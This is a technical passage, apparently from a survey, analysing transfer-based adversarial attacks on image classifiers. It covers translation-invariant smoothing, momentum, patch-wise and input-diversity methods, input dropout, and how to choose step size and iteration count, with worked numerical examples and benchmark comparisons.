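A shortcut reduces the 225 gradient computations to one. By the chain rule, the gradient for a shifted copy equals the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same shift. Dong, Pang and colleagues then assume that the gradient at the shifted image is nearly the same as at the original. All 225 terms become shifted versions of a single gradient, and their weighted sum is the convolution W ∗ ∇J(x, y).

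They justify this assumption by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, which tend to recognise an object wherever it appears, and they checked that the loss of four networks changed smoothly over shifts of up to 10 pixels. But the assumption is about the gradient of the loss, not the loss itself. If shifting the image left the loss exactly unchanged, the gradient would move with the image. Moving it back would restore the original gradient, so all 225 terms would be identical and averaging them would smooth nothing. The shortcut needs the gradient to stay in place while the image moves. It seems safer to think of TI as a smoothing filter that works in practice than as a faithful average over shifted images.

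Here is what the filter does to five neighbouring pixels in a row, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +4 | −1 | +3 | −2 | +5 |
| Smoothed gradient | | +1.25 | +0.75 | +1.00 | |

The end pixels also depend on neighbours outside the row. Without smoothing, the signs of the middle three pixels alternate. After smoothing, all three are positive, so the attack brightens them together. Smoothing makes the perturbation coarser, but each pixel still moves by the full step because the sign function comes after the convolution.

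Dong, Pang and colleagues compared three smoothing kernels on the 1,000 contest images. With DI switched on and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack success rate on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 was 32.6% for equal weights, 45.2% for weights that fall off linearly from the centre, and 46.9% for a Gaussian. They chose the Gaussian. Success against five defences rose with kernel size up to about 15×15, then levelled off. The paper is ambiguous about the Gaussian's width. The formula sets the standard deviation to k/√3, about 4.0 pixels for a 15×15 kernel, but according to the text the kernel's radius is three standard deviations, which would make the standard deviation 2.3 pixels.

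TI-DIM, the combination of DI and TI, fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average when it used four ordinary networks together as surrogates. Without smoothing, the average was 61.9%. Smoothing raised the success rate from 57.7% to 82.6% against the denoiser that won the contest, but only from 82.5% to 83.4% against JPEG compression.

For ordinary targets, they used a 7×7 kernel instead, reasoning that ordinary networks already rely on similar regions. Xie and colleagues later kept the kernel at 15×15 for every target, which affects their baseline.

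### Momentum

Under the sign attack, a tiny change in a pixel's gradient from positive to negative reverses that pixel's whole step. Momentum makes the direction depend on several gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, borrowed momentum from neural network training, where a running sum of gradients carries the search past small bumps in the loss. They argued that I-FGSM gets stuck in poor local maxima, where the surrogate's loss peaks for reasons peculiar to that model.

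On its own, MI replaces the gradient in I-FGSM with

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y)/‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁.

The division is there because gradients differ greatly in size from one step to the next, and without it the largest would dominate the sum. Two steps on an image of three pixels show both effects, with μ = 1 and α = 1.6:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient (L1 norm 1.0) | +0.60 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
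| Second gradient (L1 norm 0.1) | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Second gradient, normalised | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Running sum after two steps | +0.40 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| Total change under I-FGSM | 0 | −3.2 | 0 |
| Total change under MI | +3.2 | −3.2 | 0 |

I-FGSM raises the first pixel by 1.6 and then lowers it by 1.6, so the two steps cancel. MI raises it both times, because the positive first gradient outweighs the negative second one. MI still reverses the third pixel, because that pixel's second gradient is stronger than its first after normalisation. Without normalisation, the two gradients would have summed to +0.07 and MI would have kept raising the pixel.

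When μ = 1, every past gradient counts equally, so at the tenth step the newest gradient carries one tenth of the total weight. Dong, Liao and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 and found that transfer from Inception-v3 peaked at around 1.0. They also found that the cosine similarity between successive perturbations was higher for MI than for I-FGSM, so MI's direction does change less from step to step.

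Steadier updates also make the overall perturbation larger, which could explain part of the gain. With α = ε/T, a pixel reaches the limit of 16 only if all ten updates move it in the same direction. Under I-FGSM, pixels that change direction stay short of the limit, whereas MI moves more of them towards it. Dong, Liao and colleagues mention this as another possible reason for better transfer. Two attacks with the same ε may therefore change the image by different amounts, and FGSM changes it the most.

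The main test used 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven models classified correctly, with ten steps at ε = 16. Adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 28.2% of the time with FGSM, 22.8% with I-FGSM and 48.8% with MI. The rates against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 were 11.3%, 7.5% and 15.1%. The team used MI for both of its wins in the 2017 contest. Its untargeted entry attacked eight models at once by averaging their logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities.

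In the 2018 tests, adding momentum to DI raised transfer success from 53.8% to 78.9%, with ResNet-152 as the source model and Inception-v3 as the target. When Xie and colleagues added both momentum and the 15×15 kernel to DI, success between the same two models rose only from 62.1% to 64.0%, but success against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 rose from 22.7% to 63.8%. The two papers used different images and step sizes, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the large kernel probably cancelled much of the gain from momentum on the ordinary target. A new attack that beats DI-TI-MI on ordinary models may therefore be beating a baseline whose kernel is poorly suited to them.

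Xie and colleagues' DI-TI-MI and Dong, Pang and colleagues' TI-DIM appear to be the same attack, run with the same settings on the same 1,000 images. Their success rates on the three adversarially trained Inception-type models still differ by 2.0 to 13.1 points, depending on the surrogate and target. The widest gap, 49.5% against 62.6%, is for examples generated on ResNet-152 and tested on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. A difference of a few points between attacks from different papers is well within this range.

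### Looking ahead and spreading the excess

The Nesterov method, NI, differs from MI only in that it computes the gradient at xₜ + α·μ·gₜ, roughly where the running sum is about to take the image, instead of at xₜ. If the momentum is about to carry the image past a peak, the gradient on the far side points back, and the attack can change direction one step earlier.

Taken literally, the published NI formula gives almost no look-ahead. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and after division by the L1 norm, the absolute values of the gradient add up to 1. Even after nine steps, the average look-ahead would be less than 0.0001 on the 0 to 255 scale. For the look-ahead to have any real effect, the code has to divide by the average absolute value instead, which makes typical entries about 1 and the look-ahead comparable to a step. MI gives the same result with either divisor because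 it uses only the signs of the accumulated gradient, so someone who adds NI to a working MI attack can easily miss the problem.

The patch-wise attack, PI, starts from the updates that clipping would throw away. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, reasoned that the features a network extracts at a pixel depend on the region around it, and that different networks concentrate on different regions. A perturbation should therefore act on patches, not on single pixels. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, with a few symbols renamed, each update is:

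1. v = β·(ε/T)·sign(∇J(xₜ, y)), an ordinary step enlarged by a factor β.
2. c = aₜ + v, where aₜ is the total of all earlier updates before clipping.
3. C = sign(c)·max(|c| − ε, 0), the part of that total that lies beyond the budget.
4. u = v + λ·sign(W ∗ C), which adds a push of size λ wherever the excess spreads.
5. aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + u and xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + u).

Xie and colleagues set β = 10, so with ε = 16 and T = 10 the enlarged step is 16, the whole budget. After the first update, every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at its limit and there is no excess. If a pixel's gradient has the same sign at the second step, its total becomes 32, of which 16 is excess. The kernel spreads this excess over the surrounding pixels and pushes them in the same direction. If the sign reverses, the total is 0 and nothing spreads. A pixel therefore affects its neighbours only when its gradient keeps the same sign,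 and the effect is greatest on neighbours whose own gradients have the opposite sign.

Gao and colleagues reported average improvements of 9.2% on defended models and 3.7% on ordinary ones over the best earlier attacks. Xie and colleagues found a similar benefit when they replaced MI with PI. With four surrogates, success rates on the three adversarially trained Inception-type models rose from 75.6–80.0% to 83.4–89.3%.

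### The five methods in one benchmark

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DI, TI and NI all include momentum, so MI is the right baseline for them. PI builds directly on I-FGSM. The second and third columns of rates below are averages of the results for individual models, excluding the surrogate, ResNet-50.

| Attack | Printed average, all 13 | Seven undefended targets | Five defences | Diffusion purification |
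|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 8.7% |
| MI | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 13.3% |
| NI | 40.0% | 37.6% | 31.4% | 12.7% |
| PI | 44.7% | 38.7% | 42.2% | 38.3% |
| DI | 49.6% | 50.9% | 38.1% | 19.9% |
| TI | 38.8% | 31.1% | 37.7% | 32.3% |

DI has the highest overall average and leads clearly on undefended targets, including the transformers. On Swin, its success rate was 45.3%, compared with 28.1% for MI. NI's small advantage over MI comes entirely from undefended models, especially VGG-16, where it scored 66.5% against MI's 57.9%. PI is the best of the five against defences, but it reached only 20.6% on Swin, less than MI.

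TI's overall average is only half a point above MI's because its losses on standard models mostly cancel its gains against defences. Compared with MI, TI loses a total of 24.4 points over the eight standard models (including the surrogate) and gains 30.8 over the five defences, a net gain of 6.4 points across thirteen targets. The biggest loss is on Swin, where success fell from 28.1% to 19.0%, and the biggest gain is 19 points on diffusion purification. Dong, Pang and colleagues used two kernel sizes because of this same division between standard and defended targets.

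TI probably does better against purification because its perturbations are coarse. This defence adds random noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove it before classification. A perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel resembles the noise and is likely to be removed with it. Patches several pixels wide look more like part of the picture, so more of them should survive. PI also produces patches, by a different method and without momentum, and its success rate against this defence is even higher. TI (32.5%) and PI (35.0%) also do better than MI (27.4%) against the defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image.

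However, coarseness doesn't help against every method that cleans the image. Against NRP, a trained network that is the other purifier in the benchmark, TI scored 56.6%, slightly below MI's 58.5%. PGN, the attack that penalises large gradients, uses no kernel but still fooled diffusion purification 44.5% of the time.

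## Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The benchmark gives all of these methods ten steps of 1.6. Those numbers follow the usual rule,

α = ε/T,

which keeps every pixel within the budget without any clipping. Xie and colleagues say the rule exists to prevent "gradient overflow", meaning movement that clipping would discard.

The rule also ties the step size to the number of steps. Raising T from 10 to 50 cuts the step from 1.6 to 0.32, so the total distance a pixel can travel stays at 16. Varying T under the rule therefore compares fine and coarse paths of the same length, and can't show whether a longer path would help. The original I-FGSM did not quite follow the rule, since its 20 steps of 1 let a pixel travel 20 units within a budget of 16.

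### The iteration framework

Xie and colleagues separate the two settings:

α = ε/η and T = σ·η, where η ≥ 1, σ ≥ 1 and T is a whole number.

Here η is the number of steps a pixel needs to get from its clean value to the limit. Because αT = σε, σ is the total length of the run's steps as a multiple of the budget ε. Setting σ = 1 gives the usual rule, α = ε/T. With a larger σ, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit before the run ends, and clipping holds it there.

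Most published settings fit on this scale, including those of papers that never mention it:

| Setting | ε | α | T | η | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I-FGSM, original | 16 | 1 | 20 | 16 | 1.25 |
| I-FGSM, usual rule | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Region fitting | 16 | 16 | T | 1 | T |
| Xie and colleagues, final choice | 16 | 1.6 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Gubri and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
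| Wu and colleagues, short run | 15 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, long run | 15 | 1 | 100 | 15 | 6.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues, momentum attack | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, I-FGSM | 4 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 100 |

Region fitting, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes every step as large as the budget. The first update moves each pixel to one of its two limits, as FGSM does. With a budget of 16, each later update leaves the pixel at its limit or moves it by 16, so its total change from the clean value is always +16, −16 or 0.

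The introduction to the 2021 paper credits the improvement to "a large constant step size" and more iterations. After their tests, however, Xie and colleagues chose a step size of 1.6, which is what the usual rule gives for ten steps, and ran the attack for 50 steps. Their final attack therefore changes σ from 1 to 5 and leaves η at 10. A reader who relies only on the introduction and sets α = 16 will run region fitting, not the attack behind the paper's main results.

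### What a longer run does to a pixel

The effect of σ is easiest to see on a single pixel. Suppose that each update raises the pixel by 1.6 with probability 0.6 and lowers it by 1.6 with probability 0.4, independently of all the other updates. The average movement per step is

0.6 × 1.6 − 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.32,

so after ten steps the average shift is 3.2, a fifth of the budget. Only 0.6% of such pixels reach +16, since that takes ten upward moves in a row, and 17% end up below their clean value even though most updates push them up.

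Without clipping, the average shift would be 16 after 50 steps and would keep growing. With clipping, a pixel at +16 can't go higher but can still move down, so the average rises more slowly and then levels off. In the long run, each position becomes 1.5 times as likely as the one below it, because 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the average shift is about 12.8. After 50 steps, the average is about 10.6, and roughly a quarter of such pixels are at +16.

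A run of 50 steps therefore uses much more of the budget than a run of ten. It raises the average shift at this pixel from 3.2 to 10.6, which more than triples the pixel's effect on the target's loss in the straight-line account of transfer. The effect is to increase the loss if the target's gradient has the sign that the surrogate's gradient usually has at this pixel, and to reduce it if the sign is the opposite. The larger changes may also be easier to see, even though ε is the same.

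Taking more steps under the usual rule would not have this effect, because when σ = 1 the average shift is T × 0.2 × ε/T = 3.2 for any number of steps T, including FGSM's single step.

Extra steps mainly move pixels whose update direction on the surrogate is less consistent. A pixel whose updates are upward with probability 0.9 has moved by 12.8 on average after ten steps, and many more steps raise that average only to 15.8. For a pixel with probability 0.6, the average rises from 3.2 to 12.8. If weak tendencies are more often specific to the surrogate than strong ones, this would explain why success on other models can rise at first and later fall. This is a conjecture, since none of the experiments below recorded how often each pixel's gradient changed sign.

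The same pixel behaves differently when the steps are larger:

| Step size | η | Average shift in the long run | Chance of being below the clean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4.2 | 21% |
| 8 | 2 | 6.1 | 19% |
| 3.2 | 5 | 10.0 | 8% |
| 1.6 | 10 | 12.8 | 1% |

With a step of 16, two consecutive downward updates move a pixel from the upper limit to the lower one, so its final value depends mostly on the last few gradients. With a step of 1.6, the same change takes at least 20 downward updates. Small steps with clipping therefore average over many gradients, much as momentum does, but they need a long run. Large steps get close to their long-run average within a few updates, after which more steps replace the perturbation without improving it.

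Real updates are not independent. A large step may carry the image past a peak in the loss, which makes a reversal more likely, while momentum makes reversals less likely. The calculation shows how updates use up the perturbation budget, but it cannot predict a success rate.

### What Xie and colleagues measured

Xie and colleagues ran DI-TI-MI on Inception-v3 with ten equally spaced step sizes from 1.6 to 16 and recorded success after each step, up to 50 steps. For the smallest and largest step sizes, they continued to 200 steps. The targets were three undefended models (Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152) and the three Inception-type networks defended by adversarial training.

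On the undefended targets, the average success rate over the ten step sizes was 6.9 percentage points higher with 50 steps than with ten. The ten-step attack with α = 1.6 succeeded 58.3% of the time on average against the same three models. The gain at α = 1.6 was probably larger than 6.9 points, because a run with α = 16 already has σ = 10 after ten steps, so its success rate has had time to level off. The paper reports that larger steps reach a high success rate sooner.

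Large steps worked better against undefended target models, and small steps worked better against defended ones. Xie and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. An undefended model's loss resembles the surrogate's, so even a coarse search finds a point where both losses are high. A defended model's loss resembles it less, so only a fine search finds such a point. This is plausible, but nobody measured the resemblance in these runs. Averaging could also explain the result. If a defended model shares only the steadier part of the surrogate's gradient, an attack that averages over more gradients should work better against it.

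DI-TI-MI's success against defended targets first rose with the number of steps and then fell, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Adding input dropout changed this pattern.

The group also plotted the part of the perturbation that clipping removed. It removed nothing at the tenth step, some at the eleventh, and more after that, until the removed part took on a nearly fixed shape. They interpret this as a balance between the gradient, which raises the loss, and clipping, which lowers it. The single pixel reaches the same kind of balance when the upward moves it loses at the limit offset its tendency to move up.

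They chose a step size of 1.6 and 50 steps as a compromise. Small steps suit the defended models but need more iterations to help, and 50 steps require five times as many gradient computations as ten. They tuned both values on the same images and six targets used in their main single-surrogate results. This probably inflated those results only slightly, because they had few settings to choose from, but it is unclear whether 50 steps would work well for any other target.

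### Longer runs on other surrogates

The best independent support for 50 steps comes from Gubri and colleagues, who tuned the number of steps for plain I-FGSM on ResNet-50 surrogates. With a budget of 4 and a step size of 0.4, success peaked at around 50 steps on all eight targets, which ranged from another ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. Their budget is a quarter of the 2021 paper's and their attack uses neither momentum nor random resizing, yet the peak is at the same η = 10 and σ = 5. The agreement may be partly luck, since each group tried a limited range of settings.

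The best number of steps also changed with the surrogate. With the LGV surrogate, which uses a different set of weights at each step, 50 steps was still about best for ResNet-family targets, but success on the two Inception targets was already falling by that point. Gubri and colleagues kept 50 steps for both surrogates because it favoured their baseline, the ordinary surrogate. The best T for the same attack and surrogate can therefore depend on the target, with success peaking earlier on targets less similar to the surrogate. Similarly, as DI-TI-MI ran for more steps, its success fell on adversarially trained models while still rising on ordinary ones.

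Two experiments by Wu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of short and long untargeted runs. When I-FGSM went from five steps of size 5 to 100 steps of size 1, its success rate rose from 58.7% to 62.2% for examples made on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-13, and from 15.9% to 24.1% for examples made on VGG-13 and tested on DenseNet-121. The experiments used different random images, and the longer run also used smaller steps, so the gains cannot be attributed to the number of steps alone.

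Wu and colleagues' only direct test of step size and step count seems at first to show the opposite. More steps made the attack worse when α = 5 and better when the step was large, with the best results at about α = 15. But these attacks were targeted, had a budget of 20 and used ensembles of two to five surrogates. The team counted an attack as successful if the chosen wrong label was among the target model's five most probable labels. They suggest that small steps converge on a solution that overfits the surrogates, while large steps keep the search moving through areas that other models share, but they write that they do not fully understand the result.

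A step of 15 in a budget of 20 gives η = 1.3, close to region fitting. Both test targets, ResNet-152 and VGG-16, had ordinary training, so the preference for large steps agrees with what Xie and colleagues found on undefended models. The results disagree on whether a small step benefits from a longer run, but the two attacks work very differently in that case. DI-TI-MI resizes the image at random, so its gradient changes somewhat even when the image has hardly moved. Plain I-FGSM computes its next gradient on almost the same image with the same models, so its extra steps mostly refine the fit to those models.

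### Why momentum attacks usually stop at ten

In their untargeted tests, Zheng and colleagues ran I-FGSM, DI and TI for 200 steps and RAP for 400. They ran MI and two other attacks that accumulate gradients for only ten, because more steps made these attacks worse. One of those two others is called PI, but it is an enhanced form of momentum, not the patch-wise attack. In a separate comparison of runs from 25 to 200 steps, the three accumulating attacks gained nothing from the extra steps.

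Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall in transfer to "gradient over-accumulation", but the term doesn't explain why it happens. Part of the reason is that each new gradient has less influence on the running sum. With μ = 1, the newest gradient's share of the total weight falls from 10% at step 10 to 2% at step 50 and 0.5% at step 200. By then, most pixels have running sums too far from zero for one gradient to reverse their sign. These pixels stay at their limits, so more steps change only the few pixels whose sums are close to zero. This explains a plateau, but transfer would fall only if the changes to those remaining pixels made it worse.

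A smaller decay factor removes the freeze. Gubri and colleagues used μ = 0.9, at which a gradient from 20 steps earlier keeps only 12% of its original weight. In their 50-step runs, momentum improved I-FGSM on every target by 2.0 to 7.7 points when the budget limited the change to each pixel. It made the attack worse on every target when the budget limited the overall length of the perturbation, so momentum doesn't always help in long runs.

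If attacks without momentum need more than ten steps and attacks with momentum do not, a benchmark that runs every attack for ten steps underestimates the attacks without momentum. None of these papers tests this directly. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where both attacks take ten steps, MI beats I-FGSM by an average of 14.7 points on undefended targets. Gubri and colleagues found smaller gains from momentum at 50 steps, which is consistent with this explanation, but their perturbation budget, decay factor and targets also differed.

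Even with many more steps, however, I-FGSM did worse than MI in the untargeted tests by Zheng and colleagues. I-FGSM with 200 steps fooled ordinary convolutional targets 40.4% of the time, while MI with ten steps fooled them 55.1% of the time. Both attacked the same five surrogates with a step size of half the perturbation budget. Such large steps put I-FGSM at a disadvantage, because without momentum the last few gradients largely determine the perturbation. I-FGSM might have done better with 200 smaller steps.

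Momentum can also work in long runs if the gradients keep changing. Zheng and colleagues' own attack, DRAP, uses momentum with μ = 1 and improves up to 200 steps. It draws a new surrogate for every update, so over 200 steps the running sum averages gradients from 200 sets of weights instead of many nearly identical gradients from one model.

### Targeted attacks need longer runs

Targeted attacks commonly run for about 300 steps, compared with the usual 10 for untargeted attacks. Zheng and colleagues write that the region that several models assign to the chosen class is typically small. Ten steps under the usual rule may not reach the chosen class even on the surrogate.

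Their targeted attacks took 200 steps of 8 with a budget of 16, except for RAP, which took 400. Again η = 2, so these were long runs with large steps, the kind that Wu and colleagues found best for targeted attacks. A long run was not enough by itself:

| Targeted attack | Ordinary convolutional targets | Ordinary transformer-type targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| MI | 5.3% | 1.0% |
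| DI | 22.0% | 11.6% |
| DRAP | 77.6% | 56.4% |

MI had no real advantage over I-FGSM here, where both ran for 200 steps. DI did four times as well as either on the convolutional targets, and DRAP did far better still. The methods that changed the image or the surrogate between steps gained the most. DRAP also searches for flat regions and uses far more surrogate weights, so fresh gradients cannot explain all of its lead over the others.

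The result at α = 5 shows that targeted attacks do not always benefit from 300 steps. A plain attack with small steps may peak long before that, while one with random transformations can keep improving. Researchers who change an untargeted attack into a targeted one should therefore tune T again rather than copy 10 or 300 from another paper.

### What accounts for the different results

The experiments are easier to reconcile if we consider σ, the step size and the source of new gradients separately. At σ = 1, most pixels are far from their limits, so increasing the number of steps from ten to a few dozen helps many attacks simply by using more of the budget. This explains why two attacks as different as I-FGSM and DI-TI-MI both gained from σ = 5 on ordinary targets.

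Past that point, how much another step helps depends on what its gradient adds. If the image, the surrogate and the transformation are almost the same as at the previous step, the new gradient mostly fits the image more closely to the surrogate. Random resizing or a new set of weights delays this. A large step also delays it by moving the image far enough to change the gradient, but it undoes more of the progress from earlier steps.

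How soon further refinement starts to reduce transfer depends on the target. A target similar to the surrogate shares more of the surrogate's fine detail, so an attack can fit that detail for longer before transfer drops. This is most likely why the LGV runs peaked earlier on Inception targets than on ResNets. It also suggests that no single T will be best for both ordinary and adversarially trained targets.

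This account does not explain why DI-TI-MI does better with large steps on undefended models even after 50 steps, when small steps have had time to use most of the perturbation budget. A proper test would run all of these attacks over the same grid of step sizes, step counts and targets, which no one has done.

### Changing the step during the run

The step size α can vary, in which case σ is the sum of all the step sizes divided by ε. The pixel calculation suggests starting with large steps and ending with small ones. The large steps use the budget quickly, and the small ones can then correct pixels that ended up on the wrong side. If the order were reversed, a single late step of 16 could undo ten earlier steps of 1.6.

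Schedules can also change parts of an attack other than the step size. DRAP takes ordinary steps for its first 25 updates, then begins to search for flat regions. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that this late start raised average success from 45.6% to 46.1%, and from 50.3% to 51.2% when they combined DRAP with DI. These small gains support letting the attack make some progress before adding a second objective. They are not evidence for a decreasing step, because the step size stayed at half the budget throughout.

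A step-size schedule that depends on the planned number of steps T has the same problem as α = ε/T, because changing T changes every step. Comparing two values of T therefore requires two separate runs, and any difference in the results could come from either the number of steps or the step sizes.

### Choosing T on held-out models

An attacker who cannot query the target cannot tune T on it, so a test that picks the best T for each target reports a success rate that such an attacker could not count on. Gubri and colleagues reduced this problem by using 2,000 separate images to choose a single value for all targets. However, they chose it using the same eight models that they later reported on, so the choice generalises to new images but not necessarily to new models.

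The following procedure separates both:

1. Set aside models that are neither surrogates nor final targets. Include every broad type that the final claim will cover, such as convolutional networks, transformers and adversarially trained models. A second Inception network is a poor stand-in for an unknown transformer.
2. Set aside images as well, and keep those that all the held-out models classify correctly. Otherwise clean errors will blur the curve.
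3. Fix the budget and a few step sizes, such as 1.6, 3.2, 8 and 16. For each one, run the attack once for 200 steps, or 300 if it is targeted, and save the image after 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps, and at the end of any longer run.
4. Test every saved image on every held-out model, and plot success against T separately for each type of model. An average over all of them can hide a rise on ordinary models and a fall on defended ones.
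5. Choose the smallest T whose success is within sampling error of the peak. If the types disagree, choose for the type that the final target most likely belongs to, or report both settings.
6. Fix α and T, and only then run the attack on the final images and targets.

Because the step size α does not depend on the number of steps T, the first ten steps of a 200-step run are the same as a ten-step attack. Saving images during that one run therefore gives results for every length up to 200 steps. With α = ε/T, each length would need its own run.

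Sampling error is easy to underestimate in step 5. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 60%, the standard error of a single rate is about 1.5 points. Comparing two values of T on the same images is more precise. Suppose 50 images fool the model only at T = 50 and 30 fool it only at T = 20. The difference is 2.0 points with a standard error of about 0.9, which is at most weak evidence after trying many settings. Attacks with random resizing also need several runs with different random seeds.

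When there are too few models to set any aside permanently, the experimenter can hold out each one in turn. With six targets, the experimenter chooses α and T on five, reports the result on the sixth, and repeats until each has been held out once. Closely related models should be held out together. The three adversarially trained networks in the 2021 paper are all of the Inception type, so tuning on two of them and testing on the third would give little evidence about other defences.

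One more check shows whether a longer run found a better direction or only made the perturbation larger. Without computing more gradients, it moves every changed pixel in the ten-step example to its limit in the direction it has already moved, which gives x + ε·sign(x₁₀ − x), clipped to the 0 to 255 range. If the enlarged example transfers about as well as the 50-step one, the remaining 40 steps mostly made the perturbation larger. If it transfers clearly worse, the later gradients also improved the signs of the pixel changes.

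## Dropping input pixels while the attack runs

A longer run helps transfer only while the new gradients keep differing from the old ones. In DI-TI-MI, random resizing provides the variety. Input dropout adds another source. Xie and colleagues call I-FGSM with this addition IDI-FGSM. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a mask m with one entry for every value in the image. Each entry is 0 with probability γ, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise.
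2. Multiply the current image by the mask, entry by entry, to get m ⊙ xₜ.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the masked image, with respect to the values of xₜ.
4. Update the full image: xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α·sign(∇J(m ⊙ xₜ, y)) ).

The mask affects only the gradient, so the finished image has no missing values. The attack draws a new mask for each update.

Xie and colleagues give two reasons to expect better transfer. First, zeroing values removes part of the perturbation, so the surrogate classifies some of the images correctly again, which gives the attack more varied examples to work on. Second, other researchers had used dropout at test time as a defence, and a perturbation that fools the surrogate despite random deletions should better withstand other disturbances.

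Here is one update for four values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a step of 1.6 becomes 0.0125:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | +0.60 | −0.80 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the surrogate | +0.60 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Gradient | +0.02 | 0 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Updated image | +0.6125 | −0.80 | +0.0875 | −0.2875 |
| Result if the mask overwrote the image | +0.6125 | 0 | +0.0875 | −0.2875 |

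The mask multiplies the second value by zero, so changing that value cannot affect the loss. Its gradient is therefore zero, and it stays at −0.80 for this step.

These missed steps add up in a short run. With γ = 0.1 and ten steps of 1.6, a value whose gradient always has the same sign moves 14.4 on average, and only 35% of such values reach the limit of 16. A run of 50 steps removes this shortfall, so plain input dropout has more to gain from extra steps than I-FGSM does. Momentum also removes most of it, because a dropped value keeps moving with its running sum of past gradients. With TI, a dropped value also receives gradient from neighbouring values through the smoothing kernel.

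### Details that change the attack

The published formula also multiplies the dropout output by 1 − γ, so the input to the surrogate is Drop(xₜ, 1 − γ)·(1 − γ). Xie and colleagues do not explain this factor, but it most likely cancels a rescaling in the software. Dropout functions in the common libraries divide the values they keep by the keep rate, 1 − γ, so that the average input to the next layer stays the same. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) include that division in their own formula for dropout in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*. At γ = 0.1, the division turns a kept value of 0.60 into 0.667, and multiplying by 0.9 brings it back to 0.60. The order of the arguments in Drop also supports this explanation, since the older TensorFlow function took the keep rate as its second argument.

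If Drop only zeroes values and does not rescale them, the extra factor lowers the contrast of the whole image by 10%. The attack would then resemble scale-invariant methods, which average gradients over copies of the image at several contrast levels. PyTorch's dropout function takes the drop rate, so passing 1 − γ to it deletes 90% of the image instead of 10%. Drawing the mask manually and multiplying the image by it is safer.

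The colour of dropped pixels depends on the pixel scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, zero corresponds to 127.5 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, so dropout turns them mid-grey. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same code would turn them black. Xie and colleagues write that they set "some pixels" to zero, but a library dropout function normally treats the red, green and blue values separately. Some pixels then lose only one colour, and at γ = 0.1 about 27% of pixels lose at least one of their three values.

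The paper's pseudocode for IDI-FGSM does not match the formula. It replaces the current image with the masked one before the update, as in the last row of the table. The second value would jump from −0.80 to 0, a change of 102 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than six times the budget. After 50 steps at γ = 0.1, 99.5% of values would have been set to zero at least once. The clipping line would not prevent these changes, because it keeps values between −1 and 1 but does not enforce the budget. Xie and colleagues almost certainly ran the formula. Their pseudocode for the version with several dropout rates supports this, because it computes the masked copies separately and leaves the current image unchanged. Their list of abbreviations also mistakenly has PI instead of MI in the description of DI-TI-MI with dropout.

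### Why deletion favours flat maxima

Xie and colleagues offer no derivation, but a short one links input dropout to flat maxima. Each masked value mᵢxᵢ has a mean of (1 − γ)xᵢ and a variance of γ(1 − γ)xᵢ². Expanding the loss to second order around the mean image, then averaging over all masks, gives

average of J(m ⊙ x, y) ≈ J((1 − γ)x, y) + ½·γ(1 − γ)·Σ xᵢ²·Hᵢᵢ.

Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to value i, evaluated at the mean image. It measures how sharply the loss curves when only that value changes. The first-order terms average to zero, and the terms for pairs of values also average to zero because the mask entries are independent.

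At a peak, the loss curves downwards and Hᵢᵢ is negative, so the second term lowers the average, and lowers it more at sharper peaks. Maximising the average loss therefore favours a broad peak over a slightly higher narrow one. Each update uses only one mask, so the attack follows a noisy estimate of this average. Momentum smooths the estimate over several steps.

The factor xᵢ² makes the penalty larger for pixel values further from zero. With γ = 0.1 and Hᵢᵢ = −2, the penalty is 0.058 for a value of 0.8 and 0.0009 for a value of 0.1. Input dropout therefore discourages sharpness in the brightest and darkest parts of a picture but has little effect in mid-grey areas. There is no obvious reason why this pattern should help adversarial examples transfer to other models.

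The second-order approximation is also rough, because deleting a white pixel moves it by 127.5, eight times the budget, and the expansion is not reliable over that distance. The surrogates also consist mostly of units that are linear on either side of a threshold. Between thresholds, the cross-entropy loss never curves downwards, so peaks come from where the linear pieces meet. H is therefore better understood as the average curvature over the distance that dropout moves a value than as an exact derivative.

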